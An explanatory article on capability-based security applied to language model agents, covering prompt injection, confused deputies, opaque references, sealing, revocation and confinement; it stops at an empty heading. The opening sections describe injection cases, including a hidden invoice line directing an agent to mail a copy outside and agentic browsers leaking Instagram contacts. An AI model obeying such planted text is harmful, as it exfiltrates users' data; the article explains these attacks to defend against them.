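# Giving language model agents references to objects that they can use but not read or change

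## What is a capability, and why give one to a language model agent?

A capability is an unforgeable reference that names an object and gives its holder the right to perform certain operations on it. The object may be a file, a message, a password or a database record. By 1971, operating-system designers were using capabilities to control which programs could access which files, and since 2025 several designers of language model agents have borrowed the idea. Their agents can hold a reference to a document and have the document sent somewhere without its text ever reaching the model. The designers want this because of how an agent works and how a stranger can misdirect it.

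A language model only produces text. An agent consists of a model and a program that turns some of that text into actions. The program gives the model the user's request and a list of tools, such as tools for opening and sending emails. The model responds with a tool call, which is the name of a tool and a value for each of its arguments (for sending an email, the recipient and the message body, say). The program executes the call and adds the result to the model's context, which is all the text the model uses to produce its next output. The model then writes another call or a final answer. This cycle is the agent loop. The model and the loop together form the planner, the part of the agent that chooses which tool to call next.

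The user's request and an email from a stranger end up in the same context. A conventional mail program displays the body of a message and does nothing further with it, whatever the words are. Models lack this separation. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, trace the weakness to the fact that models work directly on text and have no formal way to tell instructions from data, so a sentence in an email that has the form of a request may work as one. Prompt injection exploits this: an attacker places text in data that an agent reads, and words it so that the agent takes it for an instruction. (Researchers call this variety "indirect", because in the direct variety the user types the hostile instruction.)

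The attacker needs no access to the conversation between user and agent. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), the attacker only has to put content where the agent will come across it, in a web page, email, document or database record. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the fault as a mismatch of authority. Whoever writes a web page has the right to decide what it contains, but not what somebody else's agent does next.

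### An invoice with a hidden line

Suppose an employee asks an assistant to forward a supplier's invoice to the colleague who approves payments. The attached invoice contains a line, in white type on a white background, asking for a copy to be sent to an outside address. The planner calls the tool that opens attachments, and the program returns the invoice's text. The hidden line is now in the context along with the employee's request. If the planner treats it as an instruction, it writes two calls to the mail tool, one for the approver and one for the outside address. *AgentSys* (2026) points out that injected text can also alter the arguments of calls the agent was going to make anyway. Here, it could replace the approver's address with the attacker's.

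No later check stops the message, because the assistant is logged in as the employee, and the mail server lets the employee write to anyone. Whoever wrote the hidden line could just as well have requested last year's contracts, since the assistant can open those too.

The assistant here has ambient authority, which is power that a program has because of who runs it, without having to present a reference to the object it acts on. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) compares this to a world of doors without keys, where each door opens by itself if the person walking up to it is worthy. The paper's example is the Unix file system, where a program asks to open a file without choosing any credentials to go with the request, and the request either succeeds or fails.

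In some web browsers operated by an agent, the agent "becomes" the user, as Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) put it. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) reports tests of several such browsers, which the security firm did not name because the vendors had declined coordinated disclosure. The browsers automatically reused the user's login cookies for the agent's requests. In one test, the researchers sent an Instagram account a direct message containing instructions. When the account's owner asked for a summary of the page, the agent followed the instructions, collected contact names or snippets of other messages, and sent them to the attackers. The firm's short-term advice was that tools should not log in as the user at all, though it conceded that this removes much of the browsers' convenience.

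A milder remedy is to remove only the tools that a task does not need, and researchers have measured how well this works. Debenedetti and colleagues built AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an agent 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, team-chat, travel and banking environments. It pairs these tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 security cases, in which the tools return data containing injected text. The benchmark measures utility, which is the share of users' tasks that the agent completes, with or without an attack in progress, and the attack success rate, which is the share of security cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. A program, rather than another language model, checks the outcomes for both measures.

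One defence they tried made the model choose the tools for its task before it saw any outside text, and then use only those. An agent that only summarises emails, for example, has no sending tool for an injection to use. With GPT-4o, this defence reduced the attack success rate to 7.5%, whereas similar attacks on the undefended model succeeded in nearly half of the cases. These rates are for a 2024 model, so they have dated more than another figure from the same experiment, which describes the test cases and not the model. In 17% of the test cases, the tools that the user's task requires are also sufficient for the attack. The invoice is a case of this kind, because forwarding it requires a tool that sends, and the attacker also wants something sent. Allowing the forwarding but not the attack requires a limit on which document the agent can send and to whom.

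### Rows and columns

The usual way to write down limits of that kind is an access matrix, which Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, introduced as a general model of the schemes then in use. Each row stands for somebody or something that acts, such as a user or a program. Each column stands for an object that needs protection, and each cell lists the operations that the one may perform on the other. For the invoice it could look like this:

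| | Invoice | Supplier contracts | Payment ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | read, send | read, send | none |
| Approver | none | read | read, write |
| Assistant | read, send | read, send | none |

Ambient authority here means that the assistant's row is a copy of the employee's. The row covers the contracts too, even though the assistant's task concerns only the invoice.

Most cells of a real access matrix are empty, so no system stores the whole matrix. A system can store it by column, giving each object an access control list that records who may do what to it. When a program asks for the object by name, the system looks up on whose behalf the program is running and checks the list. A system can instead store the matrix by row, giving each program a set of capabilities. Lampson describes a capability as an object paired with the operations allowed on it. The program uses an object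 by presenting the capability, and the system need not check who is presenting it.

In principle, access lists and capabilities record the same facts. Miller and colleagues argue that they differ in use, and one of their reasons applies directly to agents. An access list points from an object to the people who may use it, so a program has to get the object's name from somewhere else. That name is only text, which anybody can learn, guess or put in an email. A capability points from the program to the object, so whoever gives the program the reference also gives it the right to use the object.

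They also observe that access lists tend to be coarse. Keeping the lists up to date is hard when the parties on them appear and disappear every few minutes, so in practice the lists contain user accounts rather than individual running programs. An assistant started for one errand has no entry of its own and runs under the employee's account.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Passing an object's name separately from the right to use it causes a problem that has been known for decades. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) illustrates it with a story, "nearly true" by his own account, about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler was in a directory called SYSX, and the staff had given it a licence to write to any file there so that it could save statistics on how people used the programming language. Users could also name a file of their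 own to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. Because the compiler had its licence, the operating system let it write to that file, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could reject names in other people's directories, but users had good reasons to send output to other directories, and some might have legitimate access to SYSX. It could reject the name of the billing file, but then someone would have to change the compiler for every new sensitive file. Tymshare added a system call that let a program state whose authority it was using for a request, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and files were not the only things that needed protecting. The last time Hardy wrote down the rule for whether a program could open a file, it contained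 fourteen "ands" and "ors".

He says the fault is that the compiler "serves two masters". It had one authority from its licence and another from the user who ran it, and it could not indicate which one it meant to use for a given write. A confused deputy is a program that can be tricked into using its own authority for somebody who lacks it. With capabilities, the compiler would hold one for the statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging output. A user with no right to write to the billing file would have no capability to give the compiler for that file, and typing the file's name would achieve nothing.

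*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) classes indirect prompt injection as the same kind of failure. The attacker initiates the action, the authority behind it is the user's, and the damage grows with the authority available at that moment. (Some authors use the term more narrowly: in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) the person without the right is the user, for example someone who asks an agent with administrator's access for all employees' salaries.)

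Hardy's remedy applies fairly directly to the invoice. The employee gives the assistant a capability to send this invoice to this approver, and the mail tool accepts nothing else. An outside address in the hidden line is then only text. Even if the planner reads the line and is deceived by it, it has no capability to send the invoice to that address.

The parallel is limited, because an injection influences the planner's choice of what to do. Hardy's compiler did exactly what its code specified, and the user exploited it by supplying a name. If the errand had required capabilities for several recipients, some of them outside the company, a deceived planner could pick the wrong one even if every capability it held was genuine. This is a reason to go further than Hardy did and keep the hidden line from reaching the planner.

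### Using without reading

That step depends on separating four powers over an object that most software grants together: naming it to indicate which object is meant, reading its contents, changing its contents, and having an operation performed on it, such as sending, printing or deleting it.

To forward an invoice, the assistant needs only the power to indicate which attachment it means and the power to have that attachment sent. But an ordinary tool for opening attachments returns the text, so the assistant can also read it. If the assistant then retypes the text into the outgoing message, it can change the text too, and an injected line could make it put in a different bank account number.

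As early as 1971, Lampson mentioned that the maker of a program might sell customers the use of it without letting them see its code. He gave the example of a compiler whose owner charges by the number of statements compiled.

For an agent, the equivalent is an opaque reference, a name that the agent can pass on but cannot use to get the contents. When the assistant looks for the invoice, the tool returns something like "attachment-1" and withholds the text. The planner writes a call that asks for attachment-1 to go to the approver. A trusted program outside the model, the resolver, replaces the reference with the file when it carries out the action. The hidden line reaches the approver inside the file but never enters the planner's context.

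Such a name is a capability only if the resolver can distinguish references the agent was given from ones it made up, and can check which operations each reference permits. The first check is needed because a model can output any string, including "attachment-2".

Designers use opaque references to keep hostile text out of the agent's context, as with the invoice, and to keep secrets from leaking out through it. An assistant that logs in to a supplier's website needs the password entered in the right field but doesn't need to know it. Anything in the context can leak through the arguments of a later tool call and, as Trail of Bits notes, also goes to an outside company's servers if that company hosts the model.

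One mechanism can serve both purposes. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), an untrusted or confidential tool result restricts which tools the agent may safely call once the result has entered the conversation. The paper's proposed planner keeps such results out of the conversation. An invoice can be both untrusted and confidential, since it may contain a hidden instruction as well as the supplier's bank details. But an assistant that cannot read the invoice also cannot notice that the total is wrong, or that the attachment is not an invoice.

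## How do capability systems make references that a holder can use but not open or alter?

Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, call a capability "an unforgeable ticket". The ticket is a pattern of bits, and programs can write bits, so a capability system needs some way to tell a reference a program was given from one it made up.

Capability systems protect references in four main ways. They keep the real reference in a table that the program cannot write to, mark it in memory with a bit that the program cannot set, rely on a programming language that has no expression for making one, or use a number too long to guess as the reference.

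### Stopping forgery

The oldest method stores capabilities in a table. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006), a dissertation on object-capability systems, builds on a supervisor that Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn proposed in 1965. A supervisor, now called a kernel, is the part of an operating system that has full control of the machine. It keeps a list of capabilities, called the C-list, for each running computation. The entry for a segment of memory, for example, may permit reading, writing, executing or some combination of these. The program never touches the entry. It has only the entry's position in the list, which it uses to ask the supervisor to read from, say, object number 3.

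The program can write any number. If its list has five entries, number 9 produces an error, and number 4 reaches an object that the program already had the right to use. The program can't edit an entry to give itself more rights, because only the supervisor can write to the memory that holds the list. Sending "number 3" to another program doesn't share the object, because the supervisor would look up the third entry in the receiving program's own list. To share an object, a program has to call the supervisor to copy the entry into the other program's list.

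As Miller notes, Unix has something very similar. When a Unix program opens a file, it receives a small integer, the file descriptor, and uses it for every later read and write. For each program, the kernel keeps a table that maps these integers to open files. One program can pass a descriptor to another through a local socket. The kernel then adds an entry for the same open file to the receiver's table, often under a different number.

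Descriptors are hard to forge, but an ordinary Unix program rarely needs to forge one, because it also has ambient authority, which lets it open any file its user can. Capsicum, included in FreeBSD since version 9.0, lets a program give up that authority by making a system call to enter capability mode. From then on, the program has only the descriptors it already holds and any that other programs send it. It can still open a file inside a directory for which it has a descriptor, but not by giving a full path. Flags on each descriptor limit the operations it permits, and a program can remove flags but not restore them. A cautious program therefore opens what it needs and enters capability mode before it processes untrusted input.

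With hardware support, a program can keep capabilities among its ordinary data instead of in a separate table. The memory has an extra bit, called a tag, for each place where a capability can be stored, and ordinary instructions cannot turn the tag on. IBM's System/38 used such tags in 1978. The best-known current design is CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions), which adds capabilities to existing types of processor. Arm, the chip designer, built it into a prototype called Morello. On a CHERI processor, a capability takes the place of a plain memory address. It contains an address, the bounds of the region its holder may access, and permissions such as reading or writing.

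If a program copies the bits of a capability using ordinary arithmetic, the result looks identical, but its tag is off, so any attempt to read memory through it fails. If the program overwrites part of a genuine capability, the processor turns the tag off. Special instructions can change a capability, but only by narrowing its bounds or removing permissions. Every valid capability is therefore derived from the few that the machine creates when it starts. Copying with the proper instruction preserves the tag, so a copy works for any other code that obtains it in the same address space. In a different process, the same address usually refers to different memory.

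A programming language can achieve much of this without special hardware. In C++, a programmer can convert an integer into a pointer, so anyone who learns or guesses an object's address can reach the object. Java does not allow this conversion. Miller lists four properties that he wants from a reference: messages sent over it arrive unaltered, only the intended object receives them, nobody can create a reference from knowledge of an address, and nobody can divert an existing reference to a different object. He writes that Java's references have all four and C++'s pointers have none. A Java object can copy a reference and pass it to another object, which can use it equally well, but the reference has no textual form that somebody could write down and type in elsewhere. The protection covers only code written in the language, so a C library loaded into the same process can still read and write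 the memory directly.

A kernel, a processor or a language runtime can enforce limits on references only among programs that run on it. References between machines with different owners usually rely on unguessable numbers. In E, the language Miller presents, an object's host picks a large random number for the object when a reference to it first leaves the host. He calls this a Swiss number, after the popular belief that anyone who knows the number of a Swiss bank account can use the account.

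The security of this method depends on the length of the number. If a host has *n* live references, each with its own random number of *b* bits, an attacker who makes *g* guesses has a chance of at most about *g* × *n* / 2^*b* of hitting any of them. If there are a million references with 128-bit numbers, an attacker who makes a billion guesses a second for a year makes about 3 × 10^16 guesses and has roughly a one in 10^16 chance of hitting a reference. Editing a genuine number is no better than guessing, because changing one digit gives a number that almost certainly refers to nothing.

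The Swiss number has to stay secret from everyone else, so the caller must check that it is talking to the right host before sending it. A reference in E's network protocol has three parts: a fingerprint of the host's public key, hints about where to find the host, and the Swiss number. The caller contacts a machine at one of the suggested addresses and checks that it holds the private key that matches the fingerprint. The caller reveals the number only after the two have set up an encrypted connection. If the machine that receives a reference is corrupt, it can misuse every reference that the objects on it hold, but it gains no others.

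A Swiss number works for anyone who has a copy, because it is data. Miller distinguishes data, which anyone has once they work out what it is, from objects, which people can access only by holding a reference. In Miller's example, one machine's operator reads a Swiss number over the telephone to another operator, who types it in. This is convenient, but a log file, a screenshot or a forwarded message can pass the number on just as easily.

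### How a program comes to hold a reference

Since programs can't forge references, they need legitimate ways to get them. The rules are simplest in an object-capability system, where a program can affect an object only by sending messages over a reference it holds. Those messages can contain other references. Miller examines everything that can happen in such a system and finds four ways a program or object can come to hold a reference. The table gives his names for them, with examples from an accounts program that uses a separate courier program for deliveries.

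| Way | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Initial conditions | The holder has the reference when the system starts | The accounts program starts with a reference to the ledger |
| Parenthood | The holder creates the object | The accounts program creates an invoice, and nothing else has a reference to it yet |
| Endowment | A creator gives a new object one of its own references | The accounts program creates a courier that has a reference to the invoice from the start |
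| Introduction | Something that holds references to two objects sends one of them to the other | The accounts program sends the courier a reference to the approver's inbox |

Assigning a new value to a variable can make a program lose a reference but cannot give it one it did not already have. To introduce the courier and the inbox, the accounts program must hold references to both, and its code must send one of them a reference to the other.

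Miller's summary is that "only connectivity begets connectivity". Someone who wants to know what the courier could ever reach can draw every object as a point and every reference as an arrow. If the drawing falls into two groups with no arrows between them, no arrow between them can ever appear, because nothing exists that could make the introduction. If a single program connects the two groups, an inspector can concentrate on that program's code. (How far this kind of reasoning can confine a hostile program was a matter of long dispute.)

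The drawing is reliable only if it shows every route between objects. Java does not meet this condition, although its references are unforgeable. Its global variables, which Java calls static, let one object leave a reference where another can pick it up, even if neither has a reference to the other. Miller places Java outside the object-capability model for this reason. Joe-E, a restricted version of Java, prevents this by requiring static variables to hold only data that never changes.

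### Handing over less

In the pure object-capability model, a reference gives its holder full and permanent access to the object, which is often too much. An auditor's program, for example, may need to read an invoice but should not be able to change it. Attenuation means deriving a weaker capability from an existing one, such as read-only access from full access.

In systems where a capability has a set of permissions attached, attenuation means deleting some of them. The 1965 supervisor let a program give a subordinate computation the right to execute a segment of memory without the right to read or write it. Capsicum's flags and CHERI's permissions work in much the same way. But the system's designers have to choose the possible permissions in advance, and they are unlikely to include one like "may send this invoice to the approver and to nobody else".

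Object-capability systems have a more general method, because a programmer can always write a new object that offers less. Morris (1973), in *Protection in Programming Languages*, describes the idea in terms of procedures. To give somebody restricted access to an object, a programmer makes the object local to a procedure and hands over the procedure. This works if other programs can run the procedure but cannot look inside it. A read-only version of an invoice could look like this:

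```
make_read_only(invoice):
    define reader:
        read():
            return invoice.read()
    return reader
```

The auditor's program receives `reader` and can call `reader.read()` to get the text. If it calls `reader.write()`, it gets an error, because `reader` has no such operation. The full reference is in `invoice`, a variable inside `reader` that no expression in the auditor's program can refer to.

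Miller calls several objects facets when they offer different operations on the same underlying state. In his example, two objects share a counter that one can only raise and the other can only lower. After two calls to the raising object, the counter is at 2. Asking the lowering object to raise the counter causes an error, and asking it to lower the counter brings it to 1. A programmer can give the two facets to different people so that each person can perform only one of the operations.

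The same method covers the case that no list of permissions is likely to include:

```
make_sender(invoice, approver):
    define sender:
        send():
            approver.receive(invoice)
    return sender
```

A program that holds only `sender` can send the invoice to the approver but cannot read the invoice, alter it or choose another recipient. `send()` takes no arguments, and the code has already fixed both the document and the address.

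A read-only facet limits what its holder can do, but it does not stop others from changing the object. The accounts program still has the full reference, and if it changes the invoice, the auditor's next call to `read()` returns the new text. A facet can also grant more access than its author intended through the values it returns. If reading a folder returns ordinary references to the files inside, someone with read-only access to the folder can write to every file in it.

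### Taking a reference back

The holder of a capability can usually pass it on, and the recipient can do the same. This makes delegation easy, but whoever first passed the capability on may not know how many copies exist. Redell's 1974 thesis, *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems*, concentrates on this conflict between distributing access freely and revoking it later.

Some pointers on IBM's System/38 contained their own access rights, so the machine did not need to check the object's permissions at each use. When an owner later changed those permissions, existing pointers kept their old rights. Early versions of OS/400, the operating system of the machine's successor, also supported such pointers, but IBM soon removed them because it had come to regard irrevocable access as a security liability.

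The pattern that bears Redell's name, the caretaker, puts an extra object between the holder and the target. Miller gives a version in E, which comes to this in pseudocode:

```
make_caretaker(target):
    enabled = true
    define forwarder:
        on any message m:
            if enabled:
                return the result of sending m to target
            else:
                fail
    define gate:
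        disable():
            enabled = false
    return forwarder, gate
```

The accounts program calls `make_caretaker(invoice)`, gives `forwarder` to the auditor's program and keeps `gate`. While `enabled` is true, `forwarder` passes on every message and returns every reply, so the auditor's program can use it as if it were the invoice. When the audit is over, the accounts program calls `gate.disable()`, and from then on every message sent to `forwarder` fails.

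The accounts program can cut off access without finding every copy of `forwarder`. Even if the auditor's program has passed it on to ten others, all the copies lead to the same object, so they stop working at the same time. To be able to cut off one recipient without affecting the rest, the accounts program makes a separate caretaker for each. A programmer can also replace the test `if enabled` with another condition, such as one that lets through only certain messages, or one that fails after a set date or number of uses.

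Disabling a caretaker affects only future requests. If the auditor's program has already read the invoice, it still has the text. A caretaker can also leak a direct reference. Suppose the invoice has an operation `latest_version()` that returns a reference to the most recent version, which may be the invoice itself. When the auditor's program calls it, the forwarder passes the call on and returns that reference. Calling `disable()` has no effect on the reference because it does not go through the caretaker.

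Miller's remedy is a membrane, a forwarder that also checks what passes through it. When a reference passes through in either direction, the membrane replaces it with a new forwarder controlled by the same gate. The reference returned by `latest_version()` is then a forwarder too, and one call to `disable()` cuts off every reference obtained through the membrane. Plain data such as numbers and text goes through unwrapped, because closing the gate can't remove what the holder has already learned.

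### Sealed boxes

A facet lets its holder make requests of the object. But sometimes a program only needs to carry something from one place to another and shouldn't be able to do anything else with it. Morris found a solution while considering a different problem: how to stop programmers from misusing each other's data.

Morris imagines a programmer who offers others a new type of data, the interval, with procedures for creating intervals, adding them and finding their endpoints. Internally, an interval is a pair of numbers with the smaller one first. Users have these pairs in their own variables, and Morris lists three things that could go wrong. A user could change an interval without using the procedures, if its representation allowed it. A user could look inside an interval. A user could also pass a procedure something that is not an interval, such as a pair with the larger number first.

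Sealing prevents all three. To seal an object is to wrap it so that its holder can pass it on but only the owner of a matching unsealer can open it. Morris proposes a function, `Createseal`, that returns a new pair of functions each time a program calls it. One of them seals a value and the other unseals it, and any other operation on the sealed value causes an error. A simple way to build such a pair uses a private table:

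```
make_seal_pair():
    contents = new private table
    seal(x):
        box = new empty object
        contents[box] = x
        return box
    unseal(box):
        if box is not in contents:
            fail
        return contents[box]
    return seal, unseal
```

Suppose the accounts program has to get a supplier's bank details to a payments program, and the only route is through the courier. The accounts program creates a pair and gives `unseal` to the payments program by introduction, over a direct reference, before the courier is involved. It then seals the details and hands over the box:

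```
seal, unseal = make_seal_pair()
payments.accept_unsealer(unseal)
box = seal("pay 900 to account 4471")
courier.deliver(box)
```

The courier has only a reference to `box`, an empty object with no operations, so there is nothing in it to read or change. The text is in the table, which only `seal` and `unseal` can reach, and the courier has neither. It could deliver an empty object of its own, but `unseal` would fail because that object isn't in the table. It could also call `make_seal_pair()` and seal false bank details, but these would go into a different table, so the payments program's `unseal` would fail on them too.

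When `unseal(box)` returns a value to the payments program, somebody with access to `seal` must therefore have put the value there. Morris distinguishes this authentication from a seal's other function, limiting access to the contents. Authentication also lets the programmer who wrote the interval procedures prove that they work. If every value that goes into `seal` has its smaller number first, then so does every value that comes out of `unseal`, whatever users have done with the boxes.

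The courier can still lose the box, keep it for later or deliver it twice. If it has two boxes from the same pair, it can also deliver the wrong one, and `unseal` will open it, because the seal protects only the contents of each box. As a precaution, the accounts program can put the invoice number and date in the box with the bank details, so that the payments program can compare them with the expected values. If the accounts program seals a reference to a document instead of text, anyone else who holds a reference that allows changes to the document can still change it while the box is on its way.

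Morris also considers what happens when a programmer makes one half of the pair public. If everybody has `unseal`, the box hides nothing, but it still proves where its contents came from. Morris calls this a trademark. If everybody has `seal` and only one program has `unseal`, anyone can leave a value in a public place for that program alone to open, but the seal doesn't show who left it. Public-key cryptography later provided the same two arrangements for data sent between machines, as digital signatures and encryption.

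He was not satisfied with using a table to build such marks. In the version he tried, the program had to search a list every time it used a marked object, and the list kept every object in memory even after all the other programs had finished with it. Some modern languages have tables that drop an entry once nothing else refers to its key. He showed how to build seals without a table, using two trademarks and a secret password object. The sealed value is a small procedure that contains the original and returns it only to a caller that presents the password. Before presenting the password, `unseal` checks that the procedure has the right trademark. Without this check, someone could pass `unseal` a fake procedure that kept the password, and could then open every sealed value.

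### Sealing in hardware

CHERI has processor instructions for sealing capabilities. Each capability contains a number called its object type, which shows whether the capability is sealed and with which seal. To seal a capability, a program needs another capability that permits sealing with a particular object type. The processor writes that object type into the new, sealed capability and leaves its tag on.

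Code that holds the sealed capability can copy it, store it in memory and pass it to other code. The code cannot use the capability to read or write the memory it points to, and cannot change its address, bounds or permissions. If the code tries to change them, the processor either stops with an error or turns the tag off. To unseal the capability, a program must present another capability that permits unsealing with the same type number. Permission to seal and permission to unseal are separate, so a programmer can grant either one without the other, as Morris suggested for his functions.

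For the bank details, the accounts program would write the text into a region of memory, make a capability that covers just that region and seal it. The courier would receive the sealed capability. It could see the region's address and length, which CHERI does not hide, but it could not read the text. This holds only if the courier has no other capability that covers the same memory. The hardware seals only the capability, not the memory, so an unsealed capability left over from an earlier task would still let the courier read the details.

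CHERI also lets a program run sealed code on sealed data without being able to unseal either itself. A programmer seals one capability for the code and another for its data with the same type number. A program that holds both can use a special instruction to jump into the code. The processor checks that the type numbers match, unseals both capabilities and starts the code at the address fixed in the sealed code capability. The caller cannot read the data or start partway through the code, which might skip a check.

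The 1965 supervisor's entry capabilities were a forerunner of this. A program that held one could call a protected procedure, but only at entry points chosen by the procedure's owner. The procedure ran with its owner's C-list, to which the supervisor added one capability chosen by the caller. It could therefore update a shared database that the caller had no right to open, but could reach only one of the caller's own objects. CHERI makes the switch in the processor, which avoids a kernel call. However, its object-type field has a fixed width, so programs on a CHERI system must share a limited supply of type numbers, whereas `Createseal` can produce new seals indefinitely.

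## What do capability systems guarantee, and what was disputed?

References spread only along existing references, so an inspector can work out, before a program runs, a set of objects that it could ever affect. The program cannot affect anything outside that set, whatever its code does. For about twenty years, though, several security researchers claimed that capability systems could not stop a program from leaking secrets.

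### Computing the bound

Suppose a system contains five objects: an accounts program, a payments program, a ledger, a courier and an approver's inbox. Four references connect them:

```
accounts program  ->  ledger
payments program  ->  ledger
accounts program  ->  courier
courier           ->  inbox
```

The inspector has not seen the courier's code and wants to know what the courier could ever affect. The safe assumption is that every object will do anything the rules allow. Under that assumption, it makes no difference which way a reference points, because the accounts program can send the courier any reference it holds, including one to itself, and the courier can then send messages back.

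The inspector starts with the courier and adds every object joined to it by an arrow in either direction, namely the accounts program and the inbox. The inspector then does the same for those two, which adds the ledger, and for the ledger, which adds the payments program. The set now contains all five objects, so the rules alone do not prevent the courier from altering the ledger.

If the inspector deletes the reference from the accounts program to the courier and restarts the search, the search adds only the inbox, so the courier can now affect only itself and the inbox. The courier can create any number of new objects, but each starts with references that came from its creator, so none of them can reach the ledger. The deletion must happen before the accounts program sends the courier a reference to the accounts program. Otherwise, that reference is a fifth arrow, and the two groups remain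 connected.

Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, point out that a bound of this kind gives either a reliable "no" or a "maybe". Knowing some of the code can turn a "maybe" into a "no". If the accounts program only sends the courier sealed boxes and ignores its replies, the courier cannot affect the ledger even with all four references in place. This conclusion depends on the inspector having read the accounts program correctly.

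The bound is useful only if programs start with few references. Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that both copy a file. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, `cp` receives two file names as text and has to open the files itself, so it needs the power to open any file the user might name. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's shell opens both files and passes `cat` two file descriptors, which are all it needs. Both programs have ambient authority anyway, so a search that starts from either one reaches all the user's files.

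### Permission and authority

Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission from authority. A program has permission to use an object if it can access the object directly, which in a capability system means holding a reference to it. Its authority covers all the effects it can have on the object, including those it causes through other programs. If Alice may read a file and sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file without having permission.

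Caretakers, the forwarding objects that let a program take back access, depend on the difference between permission and authority. An auditor's program that holds a caretaker for an invoice has permission to use the caretaker and, through it, authority to read the invoice. When the accounts program disables the caretaker, the auditor's program still holds the same references but loses its authority over the invoice. Someone who looked only at permissions would conclude that nothing had been revoked. Miller and Shapiro think this explains the persistent claim that capability systems cannot revoke access.

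They give another example of the same mistake, a 1984 proposal by Karger and Herbert that a security officer investigating an incident should get a list of everyone with access to the compromised object. In a capability system, such a list would contain the caretaker but not the auditor's program that reaches the object through it. The list would therefore become less informative as programmers restricted access more carefully.

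This distinction is also why a ban on passing references would achieve little by itself. A program that is forbidden to share its reference to an invoice can still read the invoice for someone else and send them the text. To stop a program from leaking what it can read, a system has to control every way the program can communicate.

### Which questions an algorithm can answer

The search from the courier always finishes, because each round either adds an object or ends the search. Not every protection system allows a test like this, as Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976). They modelled a system as an access matrix together with a fixed list of commands for changing it. One of their commands lets a file's owner give somebody else the right to read it:

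```
confer_read(owner, friend, file):
    if "own" is in the cell (owner, file):
        enter "read" into the cell (friend, file)
```

Other commands can delete rights, or create and destroy rows and columns. No command contains a loop. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands, from a given starting matrix, could put a particular right in a cell that lacked it, even briefly. In one of their examples, a command enters a read right and immediately deletes it. The matrix is the same before and after, but the program could read the file in between.

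Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer the safety question for every list of commands and every starting matrix. Commands can keep adding rows and columns, so the matrix can serve as the tape of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Someone can write the commands so that a right leaks exactly when the machine reaches a certain state, and no algorithm can predict for every machine whether it will reach that state.

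The paper says that it may still be possible to prove a particular system safe. It compares this to the problem of ambiguity in grammars. No algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, but designers can write a grammar for one programming language and prove that it is unambiguous. The paper also gives an algorithm for deciding safety in systems where every command performs a single operation, but calls such systems "not terribly realistic". Its own command for creating a file performs two operations, first adding a column and then entering the creator's ownership.

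In the same year, Jones, Lipton and Snyder described the take-grant model, in which safety is much easier to decide. The chapter *Foundational Results* in the textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science* reports that the time needed grows only in proportion to the size of the system. The model represents rights as labelled arrows. A program with the "take" right over another can copy any right the other has. A program with the "grant" right over another can give it any of its own rights. Programs can also create objects and give up rights.

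When every object is an active program, a program can acquire a right to an object if another program already has that right and a chain of take and grant arrows, in any direction, connects the two programs. Finding the chain takes the same kind of search as the one from the courier. Passive objects such as files complicate the condition, but the time needed to check it still grows in proportion to the size of the graph.

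Safety is decidable in capability systems because their rules for spreading references are few and fixed. Miller and Shapiro complain that readers often take the 1976 undecidability paper to mean that safety is never decidable. They read it as showing only that it is "depressingly easy" to design rules under which safety is undecidable.

### Keeping a borrowed program from talking

A company may want to run an outside vendor's tax calculator on its confidential invoices. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) calls the company's program the customer and the vendor's program the service. If the service calculates wrongly, the customer has the wrong results as evidence, but there is usually no sign if the service sends the invoices to its owner. The confinement problem is how to run an arbitrary service so that it cannot leak the customer's data.

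Lampson lists ways for a service to leak data to its owner, starting with obvious ones. The service can remember the data until its owner next calls it, write the data to a file in the owner's directory, or send a message to one of the owner's programs. It can also encode information in its bill, because the owner has to see a copy.

A more surprising method uses file locks to send a stream of bits without the service writing to any file. Some systems refuse to open a file for writing while another program is reading it, so the service needs only permission to read files that its owner can write. To receive a bit, the owner's program tries to open a data file for writing. An error means the service has the file open and counts as a 1, while success counts as a 0. Two more files let the programs signal when a bit is ready and when it has arrived.

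The simplest way to prevent leaks is total isolation, in which the confined service may not call any other program. Lampson rejects this as impractical, since even innocent requests to the operating system can leak. His alternative lets the service call programs that the customer trusts, but any other program it calls must also be confined. The service must also keep no memory between calls.

A capability system can meet much of this requirement by controlling which references a program has when it starts. KeyKOS, a capability operating system of the 1980s, did so with an object called a factory. Miller and Shapiro give a simplified version, which comes to this in pseudocode:

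```
make_factory(code):
    define factory:
        new(references):
            return a new object that runs code
                and holds only references
    return factory
```

The vendor calls `make_factory` with its calculator code and sends the company the resulting factory. To get a working calculator, the company's program calls `new` with only a reference to the invoice. A factory contains only code, which is plain data, so the calculator starts with no connection to the vendor. If the company makes two calculators, they cannot communicate with each other unless the company connects them. The company can rely on a trademark, a seal that proves where an object came from, to confirm that it has a real factory and not an imitation with a hidden reference inside.

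Miller and Shapiro compare this to buying a pocket calculator before wireless existed. The buyer might not trust the manufacturer, but could see that no wires came out of the box. If the vendor instead offers a calculator that is already running on the vendor's machine, the buyer cannot know what other references it holds, so this method cannot confine it.

Critics continued to say that capability systems could not enforce confinement. Miller and colleagues quote Karger, who wrote in his 1988 thesis that capability systems have a "fundamental inability to solve the confinement problem". Eight pages later, he explains that KeyKOS achieves confinement with factories.

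### Boebert's attack

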